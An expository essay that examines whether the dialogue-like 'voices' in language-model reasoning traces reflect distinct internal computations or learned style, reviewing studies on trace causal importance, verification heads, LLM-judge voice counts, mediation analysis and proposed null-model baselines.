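# Do the Voices in AI Reasoning Traces Do Separate Work, or Only Imitate Dialogue?

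## What apparent voices are and what would make them more than style

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Many traces read like people talking. They contain a proposal, then an interruption such as "Wait" or "But what if", and later a concession, after which the reasoning continues, often as "we". Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, named this pattern a "society of thought" and argued that it helps the models reason. Whether they are right depends on what the voices are. The voices might do separate work inside the model, or the model might only have learned a style of writing from the human dialogue in its training text.

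An apparent voice is one or more stretches of a trace that read as if a single speaker produced them. The term describes the text and implies nothing about the network. A functional perspective would be an internal state or process that researchers can tell apart from others, that recurs, and that makes its own causal contribution to the answer. Most experiments on the question use open-weight models because outsiders can inspect their traces and inner workings. The results don't automatically apply to closed commercial models.

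### How a reasoning model comes to write a trace

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the same model again on the longer text. This process produces both the trace and the answer that follows it. If a trace contains a proposal and then an objection, the same model with the same weights generated both.

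Nearly all of these networks are Transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer below and from what the network computed at earlier tokens, which it retrieves through components called attention heads. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the top of the stack turns its result into a token, which enters at the bottom on the next step.

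*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the written text, which the model uses as working memory. A short chain can run entirely within the model's layers without appearing in the text. So a model needs to write out its reasoning on some tasks and only tends to on others, and the trace may look much the same in both cases.

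Training happens in stages. First the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly human text, which includes novels, forum arguments and interview transcripts as well as worked solutions. A model at this stage is a base model. Reinforcement learning can come next, and the simplest recipe is the one that DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied to a base model to make a system called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the working sat between the required tags. Nothing graded the reasoning itself. Each attempt $i$ then got a score relative to its group of $G$ attempts:

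$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, and each right answer earns 1 and each wrong one 0 (ignoring the formatting reward), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The normalized scores are then about +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. During this training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

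Training scores each attempt as a whole. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this kind of training as reinforcing any trace that yields a correct answer. If a correct trace contains the word "Wait", training makes "Wait" more likely along with the arithmetic, whether or not the word helped. Over many attempts, a useless phrase should appear about as often in incorrect traces as in correct ones, so the increases and decreases should roughly cancel. That leaves the phrase about as likely as before, so a harmless habit from the base model can survive.

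During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero the word "wait" did suddenly become more common in passages where the model reconsidered its work, in what DeepSeek-AI called an "anthropomorphic tone". (The later model, DeepSeek-R1 proper, also trained on conversational examples, so its style has more than one source.)

### A puzzle to think with

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle that researchers like because it forces a model to search and the answer is easy to check. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the goal is to reach 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Assuming every number must be used exactly once, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Without that rule, 25 + 3 + 4 would also be a solution, even though it omits the 30.

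Here is a trace for the puzzle. It is invented, and no model wrote it.

> Let's just add some up. 25 + 3 + 4 = 32. Done! Wait, that leaves out the 30, and we have to use all four. Right, so what if we make 8 first and multiply by 4? 30 − 25 is 5, and 5 + 3 is 8. Let me check: 8 × 4 = 32, and each number appears once. Good.

Most readers will hear two people in this, a hasty one who proposes and a careful one who checks. The careful one is useful, at least in the text, because the answer would have been wrong without the remark about the 30. This doesn't establish whether anything in a network corresponds to either of them.

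### Four claims

Someone who holds that the voices are "real" could mean at least four things:

1. The model uses the text of the trace in reaching its answer.
2. The conversational form of the text helps, over and above its content.
3. The model has separable internal states that match the voices.
4. Those states make different contributions to the answer.

The claims get more ambitious down the list, but a later claim can be true without the earlier ones. For example, a model could have a distinct internal state for checking and still write only bare equations, with no conversational form. People often cite evidence for one claim as evidence for another, so it helps to ask what would count against each.

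**Using the text.** The claim is in trouble if someone cuts the trace short, makes the model answer at once, and gets the same answer as before. In that case the trace looks like what *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls rationalisation, as opposed to computation. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned this test into a number. Let $p_T$ be the probability that the model assigns to its final answer after the full trace of $T$ tokens, and $p_k$ the probability it assigns to that same answer when the trace stops after $k$ tokens. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning, averages the distance between the two over every possible stopping point:

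$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k) \,\|\, \text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A trace scores near zero if the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that already followed instructions, on 40 tasks, rewarding only the outcome. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks, and on 18 it finished below 0.1. Where the final traces scored low both on this measure and on whether an outside model could recover the answer from them, training the same model to answer without a trace gave similar gains in accuracy. A long trace therefore can't be assumed to contribute to the answer. However, causal importance rose on Countdown, and it rose reliably on the tasks where training had added more than 50 points of accuracy.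 The claim therefore depends on the task, and it is fairly well supported for puzzles like the one above.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models trained on swapped traces lost their accuracy only on large problems, which is also consistent with this account.

Truncation can underrate a voice that checks for errors. If we cut the invented trace just before "Let me check", the model would presumably still answer correctly, so the check would score as idle. On an attempt with an arithmetic slip, the same sentence might have saved the answer. A check often does nothing when it finds nothing wrong, so a low score for one such stretch is weak evidence that checking is useless in general.

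*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a trace can influence an answer even if it leaves out or misstates some of what drove that answer. A trace can therefore be used without being faithful, and the claim here requires only that it be used.

If the text of a trace does matter, it may matter only because it contains the right sums and the right objection. To test whether the conversational form also matters, researchers could rewrite the trace flatly: "25 + 3 + 4 = 32 omits 30 and is invalid. (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32 uses all four numbers." If the model does just as well when it continues from such rewrites, or learns just as well from them, the conversational form adds nothing. The rewrite has to keep the objection about the 30. Dropping it along with the "Wait" would change both content and form, so a fall in accuracy wouldn't show which of them mattered.

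At least one existing result shows that a model can catch its own mistakes without staging a conversation. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained the base version of Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with the DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe. Their model settled into a rigid format. When asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it listed its attempts, marking each failure "(not 28)" and the successful attempt, 40 × 14 / 20, "(this works)". The model proposes and checks answers, but its output doesn't read like two people talking. The result leaves open whether a more conversational model would have done better on the same puzzles.

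**Matching internal states.** If the checking voice is more than style, an internal state should appear whenever that voice does, across different puzzles. Researchers should be able to detect this state from the activations even when the vocabulary and position in the trace don't indicate which voice is present. Showing that activations differ between proposing and checking passages is not enough, because the words differ too. The claim would be weaker if random directions in the activations did as well as those supposed to represent the voices, or if the "checker" state were hard to distinguish from the "proposer" state.

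In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) extracted directions in activation space for eight reasoning roles, including a solver and a verifier. The eight directions overlapped so much that they spanned the equivalent of only two to four independent dimensions, and they did not clearly predict correct answers better than random directions did. The researchers caution that "polylogue", their word for these shifting signals, does not imply separate agents or voices.

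**Different contributions.** Even if two such states are found, they could both do the same job. An experiment could test this by disabling each in turn. With the checker off, the model should still make proposals but accept 25 + 3 + 4. With the proposer off, it should still judge a candidate it is given correctly but struggle to come up with its own. The claim that the states contribute differently fails if both interventions do the same damage, or no more damage than disabling random parts of equal size.

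Lee and colleagues have done half of that experiment. Their model always writes its verdict in the same place, so they could examine the activations just before it. A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, could be used to predict from these activations whether the model had reached the target, with accuracy above 90% in all but the first few layers. They then found 33 attention heads, out of 576, that attend to the target number in the question. Switching off all 33, or a well-chosen three, almost always stopped the model from recognising a correct solution, so it marked right answers as wrong and kept writing attempts indefinitely.

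Those heads make a contribution of their own, but they belong to a model whose traces contain no voices. They seem to help compare a result with a number in the prompt, which is a rather narrow function. Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole mechanism, and many problems have no target to compare with. Evidence for a checker with a point of view would also have to show that the component recurs across different kinds of checking and that it corresponds to what readers hear as a voice.

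### Rival explanations

There are three main ways to explain a trace that sounds like a conversation, and the evidence so far is not enough to choose between them.

The model may have learned useful patterns of speech. In human writing, a correction usually follows "Wait, that leaves out". A model that has learned this will assign more probability to corrections once those words are in the text, so writing them helps produce a correction. The resemblance to two people talking would then be superficial. If this is right, removing the conversational words should hurt performance, and the activations need not contain a lasting "checker".

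A more ambitious explanation is that the model internally represents several distinct reasoners and moves between them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. A model that can write many characters can presumably write two in one trace. But their argument concerns how one character becomes dominant, so it gives no particular reason to expect several while the model solves a single arithmetic problem. This explanation makes the strongest claim, since it requires internal states that recur, match the voices and do different jobs.

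The apparent voices may instead come from a single search process whose output happens to read as dialogue. The model tries a branch, tests it, drops it and tries another. In ordinary English, "wait" signals dropping a branch and "alternatively" signals taking up a new one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found these same words marking reconsideration in DeepSeek-R1's traces. According to *JudgeRLVR* (2026), training on final answers pushes many models towards this style, with tentative branches and explicit self-correction. The bracketed verdicts in the Countdown model above are plausibly the same sort of search without the conversational wording. If this account is right, rewording a trace to remove the dialogue style should do no harm as long as the tests remain.

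A mixture of separate work and imitated dialogue is probably more likely than either alone. For example, a search could depend partly on speech habits, with the word "Wait" triggering the next test.

Kim and colleagues write that the conversational structure "does not appear to be merely stylistic", but they aim "not to take sides" on whether a trace is a discourse among simulated people or one simulated mind that conducts such a discourse. They add that the line between the two is blurry, since some theories hold that human thought is itself an internalised conversation. Their claim about style is consistent with this neutrality because the voices can be more than style under all three explanations. Even conclusively showing that the voices matter would therefore leave open what they are.

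### Learned from people and still useful

A habit learned by imitation can still serve a function. Models probably write "Wait" because people do. People often conclude from this that it is only imitation, but that doesn't follow. A child who learns long division copies the layout from a teacher, including the carried digits, and the layout still helps the child keep track of the digits.

There is reason to expect a language model's reasoning to both imitate human language and do real work. Korbak and colleagues describe a "natural language prior", a tendency acquired in pretraining to use written reasoning much as people use language. By their account, the same text also serves as the working memory that hard problems require.

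The Countdown heads support the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues also tested the base model, before any reinforcement learning, by showing it five worked examples in the bracketed format. Switching off the 33 heads disrupted checking there too in almost every case, though some disruptions were only partial, with the model marking a right answer wrong and then recovering. Switching off just the select three heads had a weaker effect than in the trained model. Lee and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already built. If so, learning to predict text produced this part of the machinery the model uses to check its answers.

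A habit that becomes more common when a model is rewarded for correct answers doesn't necessarily help produce them. The reward applies to the whole trace, so it can also reinforce parts that contributed nothing to the answer.

Another result from the same paper shows how hard it can be to tell whether an apparent voice does separate work or is only style. Lee and colleagues repeated the intervention on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. With the relevant heads turned off, the model usually marked a correct solution as wrong at first and then corrected itself, writing for instance "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Writing "Wait" may have led the model to check again when it otherwise would not have. Or another part of the network, which the intervention missed, may have already detected the match, and "Wait" merely expressed that in English. To find out,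 someone would have to block the word and see whether the model still corrects itself.

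## Finding and counting voices in the text

Kim and colleagues used a separate language model to find the voices in reasoning traces. They had six models each solve 8,262 problems from six public benchmarks, ranging from graduate-level science questions to short logic puzzles, which produced 49,572 traces. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, are reasoning models. The other four are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests but not to reason at length, so the researchers asked them to write out their steps before answering.

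The instruction-tuned models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct make especially good comparisons because they have the same base models as R1 and QwQ, respectively. A difference within either pair is therefore unlikely to come from network size or pretraining.

### Conversational behaviours

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro served as an "LLM judge", reading each trace and counting four behaviours. "Question answering" means the trace poses a question and later answers it. A "perspective shift" is a move to a different idea, assumption or approach. "Conflict of perspectives" covers disagreement and correction, such as "Wait, that can't be right", an example from the judge's instructions. "Reconciliation" brings conflicting views together.

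The judge also counted twelve roles from a scheme that Robert Bales published in 1950 for coding discussions in small groups. Six concern the task: asking for and giving suggestions, opinions and "orientation", which is roughly information. Of the other six, three are positive (agreeing, showing solidarity and releasing tension) and three are negative (disagreeing, showing tension and showing antagonism).

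Reasoning models write far more than the others, and a longer text will contain more of almost everything. To allow for this, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression for each behaviour:

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_{m} \beta_m \text{Model}_{m,ij} + \gamma \log(\text{Len}_{ij}) + \alpha + \mu_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if trace $j$ on problem $i$ shows the behaviour more than once, and 0 otherwise. $\text{Len}_{ij}$ is the number of words in the trace. The term $\mu_i$ is a separate constant for each problem, so the regression compares models working on the same problem. Each $\beta$ is then a difference in probability between a reasoning model and its instruction-tuned relative. In percentage points, the differences were:

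| Behaviour or role | R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ minus Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 (not significant) | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |
| Asking | +18.9 | +20.0 |
| Giving | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Negative roles | +16.2 | +45.0 |
| Positive roles | +27.8 | +31.2 |

Most of these differences are large, but conflict is an important exception. Kim and colleagues report R1's results for the other three conversational behaviours in the main text, but give the result for conflict only in a supplementary table, where the difference is 1.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 2.7). This result fits the hypothesis poorly, because they define a society of thought partly by perspectives having "conversational roles that put them in competition". R1's traces do contain more conflict in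 total, with an average of 3.19 instances against 1.50 for V3. But once the regression allows for length, R1 is not significantly more likely than V3 to show repeated conflict. QwQ is much more likely to do so than its relative, so the finding depends on which pair of models we compare.

The length adjustment may itself be unreliable. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, ran QwQ and Qwen-2.5-32B on 100 mathematics problems and got responses averaging 12,504 and 700 tokens, respectively. If the lengths in Kim and colleagues' data differ nearly as much, there are few traces of similar length to compare, and the result depends on assuming that behaviours rise with the logarithm of length in the same way for every model. The adjustment could also remove part of a real difference, since internal argument is one of the things that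 makes a trace long. The lack of a difference between R1 and V3 therefore doesn't prove that their traces contain equal amounts of argument.

The counts for individual roles are more informative than the totals. Antagonism (lowering someone else's status) and solidarity (raising it) are the roles that most clearly need a second person, and both average 0.00 per trace in R1 and in QwQ. Most of the "negative" behaviour is tension, which the judge's instructions define to include expressing uncertainty, something a person working alone can do often. QwQ averages 9.65 instances of tension per trace, compared with 3.09 of disagreement.

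Kim and colleagues also measured whether paired roles appear in the same trace, as a sign of give and take. Nearly every trace contains giving information, so almost any trace that contains asking contains both roles. The index for that pair should therefore nearly equal the result for asking alone, and adds almost no information. But the values that nearly match that result, 0.189 and 0.200, are in the row for positive and negative roles, so the two rows appear to be swapped.

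The judge's counts are fairly repeatable. Kim and colleagues compared them with those of a human rater and a second model, GPT-5.2, using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters give identical counts. For conflict, it was 0.864 with the human and 0.912 with GPT-5.2. The lowest agreement with the human was 0.634, for question answering. But raters can agree on how often a definition applies even if it doesn't capture what its name suggests. In one published example, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote a sentence about throwing hatred into a fire, weighing a few synonyms and dropping a redundant adjective. The judge counted only one voice in that trace, but also two perspective shifts, a conflict of perspectives and a reconciliation.

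Conversational behaviour was also more common on harder problems. Kim and colleagues measured difficulty in two ways, by the judge's rating from 1 to 7 and by how many of the four instruction-tuned models failed. Traces averaged 6.01 conflicts on the main set of GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, against 0.50 on evaluating true-or-false expressions. The relationship was not consistent across tasks, however. A logical deduction task with the lowest difficulty rating, 1.08, averaged 3.12 conflicts, while a task on formal fallacies rated 4.15 averaged 2.05. These averages don't adjust for length, and harder problems presumably get longer traces. The results fit equally well with models producing a debate when a problem requires one and with a single solver making more false starts on hard problems.

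### From a trace to a cast of characters

Counting voices takes a separate procedure. For each trace the judge did the following:

1. It read the whole trace and stated how many distinct perspectives it contained.
2. For each perspective it filled in the BFI-10, a ten-question personality test, as if it were that perspective. The test yields scores from 1 to 5 on the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each score averages two answers.
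3. It wrote a short description of each perspective's "domain expertise and cognitive function".
4. It went through the trace in order, copied the first ten words of every turn, and named the perspective speaking. This assigned every token to a voice.

The judge therefore gave each voice a personality before marking out which lines belonged to it.

The results depend heavily on what counts as a perspective in the first step. The signs Kim and colleagues listed for the judge include words such as "but", "wait" and "let me check", corrections, movement between subproblems, and shifts between roles such as setting up a problem, calculating, verifying and summarising. They told the judge to treat "each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives". By that standard, the invented Countdown trace in the previous section has at least two voices almost by definition, and so does any homework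 in which a student stops to check a sum.

Their longest published example is an R1 trace on an organic chemistry problem, in which the judge found five perspectives. It scored one, a "Critical Verifier," 1.0 on agreeableness and 5.0 on conscientiousness. Another, a "Visualizer/Builder" who struggles to picture the molecules, got 5.0 on neuroticism. Some turns are very short. One of the verifier's reads, in full, "But with two equivalents, likely two additions", and the judge recorded both a perspective shift and a conflict in it. The judge found a single voice in DeepSeek-V3's trace on the same problem, which reached the wrong answer.

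Across all the problems, on a rough reading of the published chart, the reasoning models average about three perspectives per trace and the others about one and a half. Kim and colleagues then asked how much the voices within a trace differ. For personality they took the standard deviation of each trait across the voices:

$$P_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v_{ij}-\bar{v}_j)^2}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the score of voice $i$ on trait $j$, and $N$ is the number of voices. In the chemistry trace the agreeableness scores are 4, 4, 3, 1 and 3. Their mean is 3, and the diversity comes to about 1.10. A trace with one voice scores zero.

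With the number of voices held fixed, R1's traces were more diverse than V3's in neuroticism (a regression coefficient of 0.567), agreeableness (0.297), openness (0.110) and extraversion (0.103). They were less diverse in conscientiousness (−0.291). QwQ showed the same pattern more strongly against its relative, with coefficients of 0.825 for neuroticism and 0.490 for agreeableness. Kim and colleagues point out that this resembles findings on human teams, which seem to do better with variety in extraversion and neuroticism but worse with variety in conscientiousness.

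The personality scores may only be measuring the behaviours already counted, and the test questions make this quite plausible. Two of the ten ask whether the person "gets nervous easily" and "tends to find fault with others". A passage full of "Hmm, I'm not sure" will score as nervous, and one that corrects an error will score as finding fault. If a trace alternates between calculating, hesitating and checking, its voices will differ in neuroticism and agreeableness even if nothing in the model resembles a temperament. Conscientiousness would stay uniform because nearly every passage of competent mathematics looks thorough.

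The measure of expertise has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and computed how far the descriptions lie from their common centre. R1's traces scored higher than V3's (a coefficient of 0.179) and QwQ's higher than Qwen-2.5-32B's (0.250). But the judge had to describe each voice's "cognitive function" along with its field. The five descriptions in the chemistry trace name a planner, a source of analogies, a visualiser, a verifier and a pragmatist, all working on the same chemistry. The distance between such descriptions mostly reflects how many different things the solver did.

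Kim and colleagues also looked for evidence that didn't depend on the judge. They fed traces from four models into Llama-3.1-8B and recorded which of its internal features became active, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate components. R1's traces activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. This is a useful second measurement of the text, but one of the two metrics counts every distinct feature active anywhere in a trace, which favours long traces. The activations are also Llama's, so they don't show what happens inside R1.

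### Checking the judge against real debates

Kim and colleagues tested whether the judge can recognise voices by giving it text whose speakers are known. They took 1,196 transcripts from Intelligence Squared, a series of public debates, with two to eight participants each, then removed the speaker labels and joined each transcript into a single block of text.

The judge did well. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers, and its estimates of the number of turns had one of 0.89. To score how well the judge assigned tokens to speakers, a program first matched its voices to the real speakers in whichever way gave the most agreement. The judge assigned 82% of tokens to the right person when there were two speakers, 76% when there were three and 69% when there were four. With two speakers, random guessing would get about half of the tokens right,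 so 82% is clearly better than chance. The diversity of expertise that the judge inferred had a correlation of 0.55 with the diversity of the participants' biographies. Kim and colleagues report no such check for the personality scores.

These results show that the judge can separate speakers in transcripts that have more than one. Every transcript in the set had at least two speakers, so the validation did not test whether the judge also finds multiple voices in text by one person. A judge that reported three voices in every mathematician's private notes could have performed just as well on these debates. Testing the judge on texts by single authors thinking aloud would show how often it makes this mistake.

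A rank correlation also can't detect constant errors. It measures whether texts with more speakers get higher estimates, so a judge that always counted one speaker too many would still score a perfect 1. That error matters little in a debate among six people, but in a reasoning trace it would make a monologue look like a conversation.

Even without labels, speakers are also easier to tell apart in debates than in traces. Participants hold opposing positions for an hour or more, mention their own jobs and presumably address one another by name. The instructions for assigning turns tell the judge to include "moderator interjections" and time warnings, which suggests that Kim and colleagues wrote them with debates in mind. The researchers also report an overall accuracy of 73%, weighted by how many voices the judge found in the reasoning traces. This estimates the judge's accuracy on debates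 with the same mix of speaker counts. Nobody can compute its accuracy on the traces themselves, because they have no true speakers to compare with.

Although the same judge read all the traces, its false alarms may not cancel out when comparing models. It was instructed to treat "wait" and "let me check" as signs of a new voice, and R1 and QwQ use such phrases much more than related models do. If the judge mistakes one author's second thoughts for a second person, it would do so more often on R1 and QwQ.

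### Do the behaviours explain the accuracy advantage?

The reasoning models also get more answers right, and Kim and colleagues estimated how much of that advantage can be attributed to the behaviours they had counted. They used mediation analysis, which splits a difference in outcomes into paths. The path through one behaviour is the number of extra instances the reasoning models produce, multiplied by the change in the probability of a correct answer associated with each extra instance when the other variables stay fixed. The part of the advantage that no path accounts for is the "direct effect".

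The analysis includes eight social behaviours (the four conversational ones, plus asking, giving, positive and negative roles) and four cognitive ones (verifying, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal). It also allows for the social behaviours acting through the cognitive ones. It covers 7,738 problems because it leaves out a benchmark whose answers were hard to score.

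Reasoning models produced 4.013 more instances of question answering per trace, and each instance was associated with a 0.009 rise in the probability of being right, so the path through question answering contributes about 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. Positive roles contribute 4.017 × 0.020, or about 8 points. Perspective shifts contribute 3.273 × (−0.006), or about −2 points, and conflicts contribute about −1.7. All eight paths add up to roughly the 0.07 that Kim and colleagues report for the social behaviours together.

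So the estimated benefit comes mainly from positive roles, which in R1 consist almost entirely of agreement. Shifts in perspective and conflict between perspectives, the behaviours that most resemble a debate, are associated with slightly lower accuracy, which is strange if models gain by staging disagreements.

The analysis can't show that conflict does harm or that agreement does good, because how well the model is doing may affect what it writes. A model that has just found the right answer tends to write something like "Yes, that works", which the judge may count as agreement, and a model that is lost contradicts itself more. The analysis adjusts for the problem, but the same problem can be hard for one model and easy for another, and a model can do badly on one attempt and well on the next. A third factor could also affect both the writing and the results. If training made a model better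 at noticing errors, the model would write more corrections and get more answers right, even if writing the corrections contributed nothing.

The split between social and cognitive behaviours is shaky too, because the same judge labelled both and the definitions overlap. In the chemistry trace, a passage starting "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene" counts as a perspective shift, a conflict and an instance of backtracking. The regression then determines whether such a passage is credited to conversation or to ordinary error correction.

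The published totals don't agree either. In the supplementary text, Kim and colleagues give a total effect of 0.26, but the parts they list add up to 0.14: a direct effect of 0.06, 0.07 through social behaviours, 0.01 through social behaviours acting on cognitive ones, and about zero through cognitive behaviours alone. The full table of estimates instead has a direct effect of 0.253, which would make the social paths about 24% of the sum and fits the "more than 20%" in a figure caption. Yet in an abstract on Google's research site, Kim and colleagues put the share at "over 60%". In the preprint's abstract, dated 15 January 2026, they give no percentage and describe the behaviours as "together accounting for the accuracy advantage". The listing for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, has the same wording. The "more than 20%" figure has the best support in the published estimates,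 but it still describes a correlation. Establishing a cause requires changing the behaviour and seeing what happens to the answers, which Kim and colleagues attempted separately by steering a model and by training others.

### The same structure without speakers

Other researchers have labelled traces from some of the same models using a scheme based on Alan Schoenfeld's work in the 1980s. Schoenfeld studied hundreds of hours of recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked on mathematics problems, and divided what they did into episodes such as reading, planning, exploring and verifying. The labels describe what the solver is doing without identifying who is doing it.

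Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, applied the scheme to DeepSeek-R1 by hand-labelling 3,087 sentences from its responses to 38 questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Their seven labels are read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify and monitor. "Maybe we can try substituting different values" is labelled explore, and "Let me double-check my calculations" is labelled verify. "But wait, hold on" is labelled monitor, which covers hesitation and keeping track of progress. They also labelled whole paragraphs, because a paragraph that verifies an answer may include a sentence that plans how to check it.

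In the larger study, Li and colleagues added a label for stating the final answer and compared 15 models. They had people label 7,067 sentences, chose GPT-5 as the labeller because it agreed best with their labels (on 86% of the sentences), and used it to label all 410,991 sentences. Qwen-2.5-32B used 46% of its tokens for implementing, 3% for verifying and less than 1% for exploring, compared with 36%, 11% and 14% for QwQ. The reasoning models also looped between exploring and either monitoring or verifying, whereas the others mostly moved straight on to implementing.

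Kim and colleagues found much the same contrast, but described it in terms of separate voices. A reader would hear the loops of exploring and checking as one person proposing and another objecting. The signs of a new perspective that Kim and colleagues gave their judge, such as a shift from calculation to verification, are almost all changes of episode. Their judge could have produced its voices by detecting each change of activity and giving each activity a name and a temperament.

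Episode labels, like apparent voices, describe only the text. Li and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs had nearly the same mix of episodes as R1 itself, which is hundreds of times larger. A small model can evidently learn the outward pattern of exploring and verifying, but we can't tell from the pattern alone how well it does either.

But the episode labels do provide a baseline for testing the voices. If a trace really contains several perspectives, knowing which voice produced a passage should give us information that the episode label doesn't. For example, two verification passages assigned to different voices might catch different kinds of error, or a voice might keep the same habits when it moves from checking to planning. Kim and colleagues report no such comparison. Without one, a single solver switching between activities explains their counts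 at least as well as a group does, and with fewer assumptions.

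## Null models for voice counts and accuracy gains

Kim and colleagues used a judge to count the voices in reasoning traces, but nobody knows how many it would count in a text by one person, so a count of three is hard to interpret. A null model can supply that number. It is a procedure that lacks the property being tested but otherwise resembles the real case as closely as possible. Researchers take the same measurement on both, and if the scores match, the measurement gives no evidence for the property.

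A useful null text would have only one speaker but as much hesitation and self-correction as a real trace, which is difficult to achieve. The judge would presumably find fewer voices in a railway timetable than in a trace by DeepSeek-R1, but a timetable lacks doubts, corrections and changes of plan as well as a second speaker, and any of these could account for the difference. The comparison of R1 with DeepSeek-V3 has a milder form of this problem, because V3's traces also contain fewer questions and changes of approach.

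### Baselines for the voice count

Researchers could give the same judge, with the same instructions, any of these texts:

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Prose or think-aloud transcripts by one person | Natural language, with real doubts and corrections | A second speaker |
| A flat trace with "Wait", "Hmm" and "But" inserted at random | The content, plus as many markers as a conversational trace has | Any link between a marker and a change of mind |
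| A real trace with its sentences in random order | Every sentence, and so the vocabulary, length and markers | Replies that follow what they reply to |
| A trace spliced together from turns of unrelated traces | Coherent turns and the usual order of roles | Any response of one turn to another |

Think-aloud transcripts make a better baseline than finished prose because editing removes false starts. The transcripts would have to match the traces in subject and length, and any interviewer's remarks would have to be removed. If human thought is an internal conversation, as some theories hold, a high voice count for a mathematician working alone would be correct. But a high count would then not be evidence of anything special about reasoning models, and we couldn't use it to distinguish a group from an individual.

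Inserting markers at random tests whether the judge responds to the words alone. Its instructions tell it to look for such words, so the voice count will probably rise somewhat. If it rises to R1's level, R1's vocabulary is enough to explain R1's count.

Shuffling the sentences is easy, but it can raise or lower a score. Reconciliations should become rarer, because a disagreement may now come after its resolution. The number of voices might go up, because shuffled text changes direction after every sentence. A high count in shuffled text would suggest that the judge finds voices even without an exchange, but a low count would be easier to interpret.

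Splicing is the most direct test of interaction. Researchers could replace each checking passage with one from another trace, so that the objection concerns something the trace never proposed. If the replacement comes from a different problem, the judge may detect the splice from the change of subject alone. Using a replacement from another trace on the same problem makes the test harder and more informative.

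Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge counts an average of 2.9 voices in 200 real traces and 2.6 in 200 texts by single authors. The single-author texts have one speaker each, so the judge adds about 1.6 voices to writing of this kind. The 2.9 alone is therefore not evidence that a typical trace has about three speakers. Of the 1.9 voices the judge counts beyond the first in real traces, only 0.3, or about 16%, exceed the count for a single author.

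If the counts have a standard deviation of 1.2 in both sets, the standard error of the difference is 0.12, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. So the difference is probably real, but it need not come from extra speakers. The traces might contain more corrections, and comparing texts with equal numbers of corrections would test this. If the single-author texts had scored 1.2, the gap of 1.7 would be much harder to explain without extra speakers.

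No published study appears to have run any of these four baselines on the voices in reasoning traces, although they need no training or access to a model's weights, only existing text and a few hundred calls to the judge.

### Several attempts with no exchange

The claim that voices improve accuracy needs a different null model, because several attempts at a problem can do better than one even when none of them uses the others. A trace that tries five approaches might benefit in this way and still read like an argument between voices.

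The usual way to measure the effect is majority voting, also known as self-consistency. A model answers the same question several times from scratch, and the most common answer wins. Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, there is only one wrong answer, and errors are independent. Then a vote among nine attempts is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{9-k} \approx 0.73$$

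So voting raises accuracy by 13 points without any discussion. If wrong answers are spread over many options, the right answer can win with well under half the votes. If the attempts tend to make the same mistake, voting helps less and may make that mistake more likely in the final answer.

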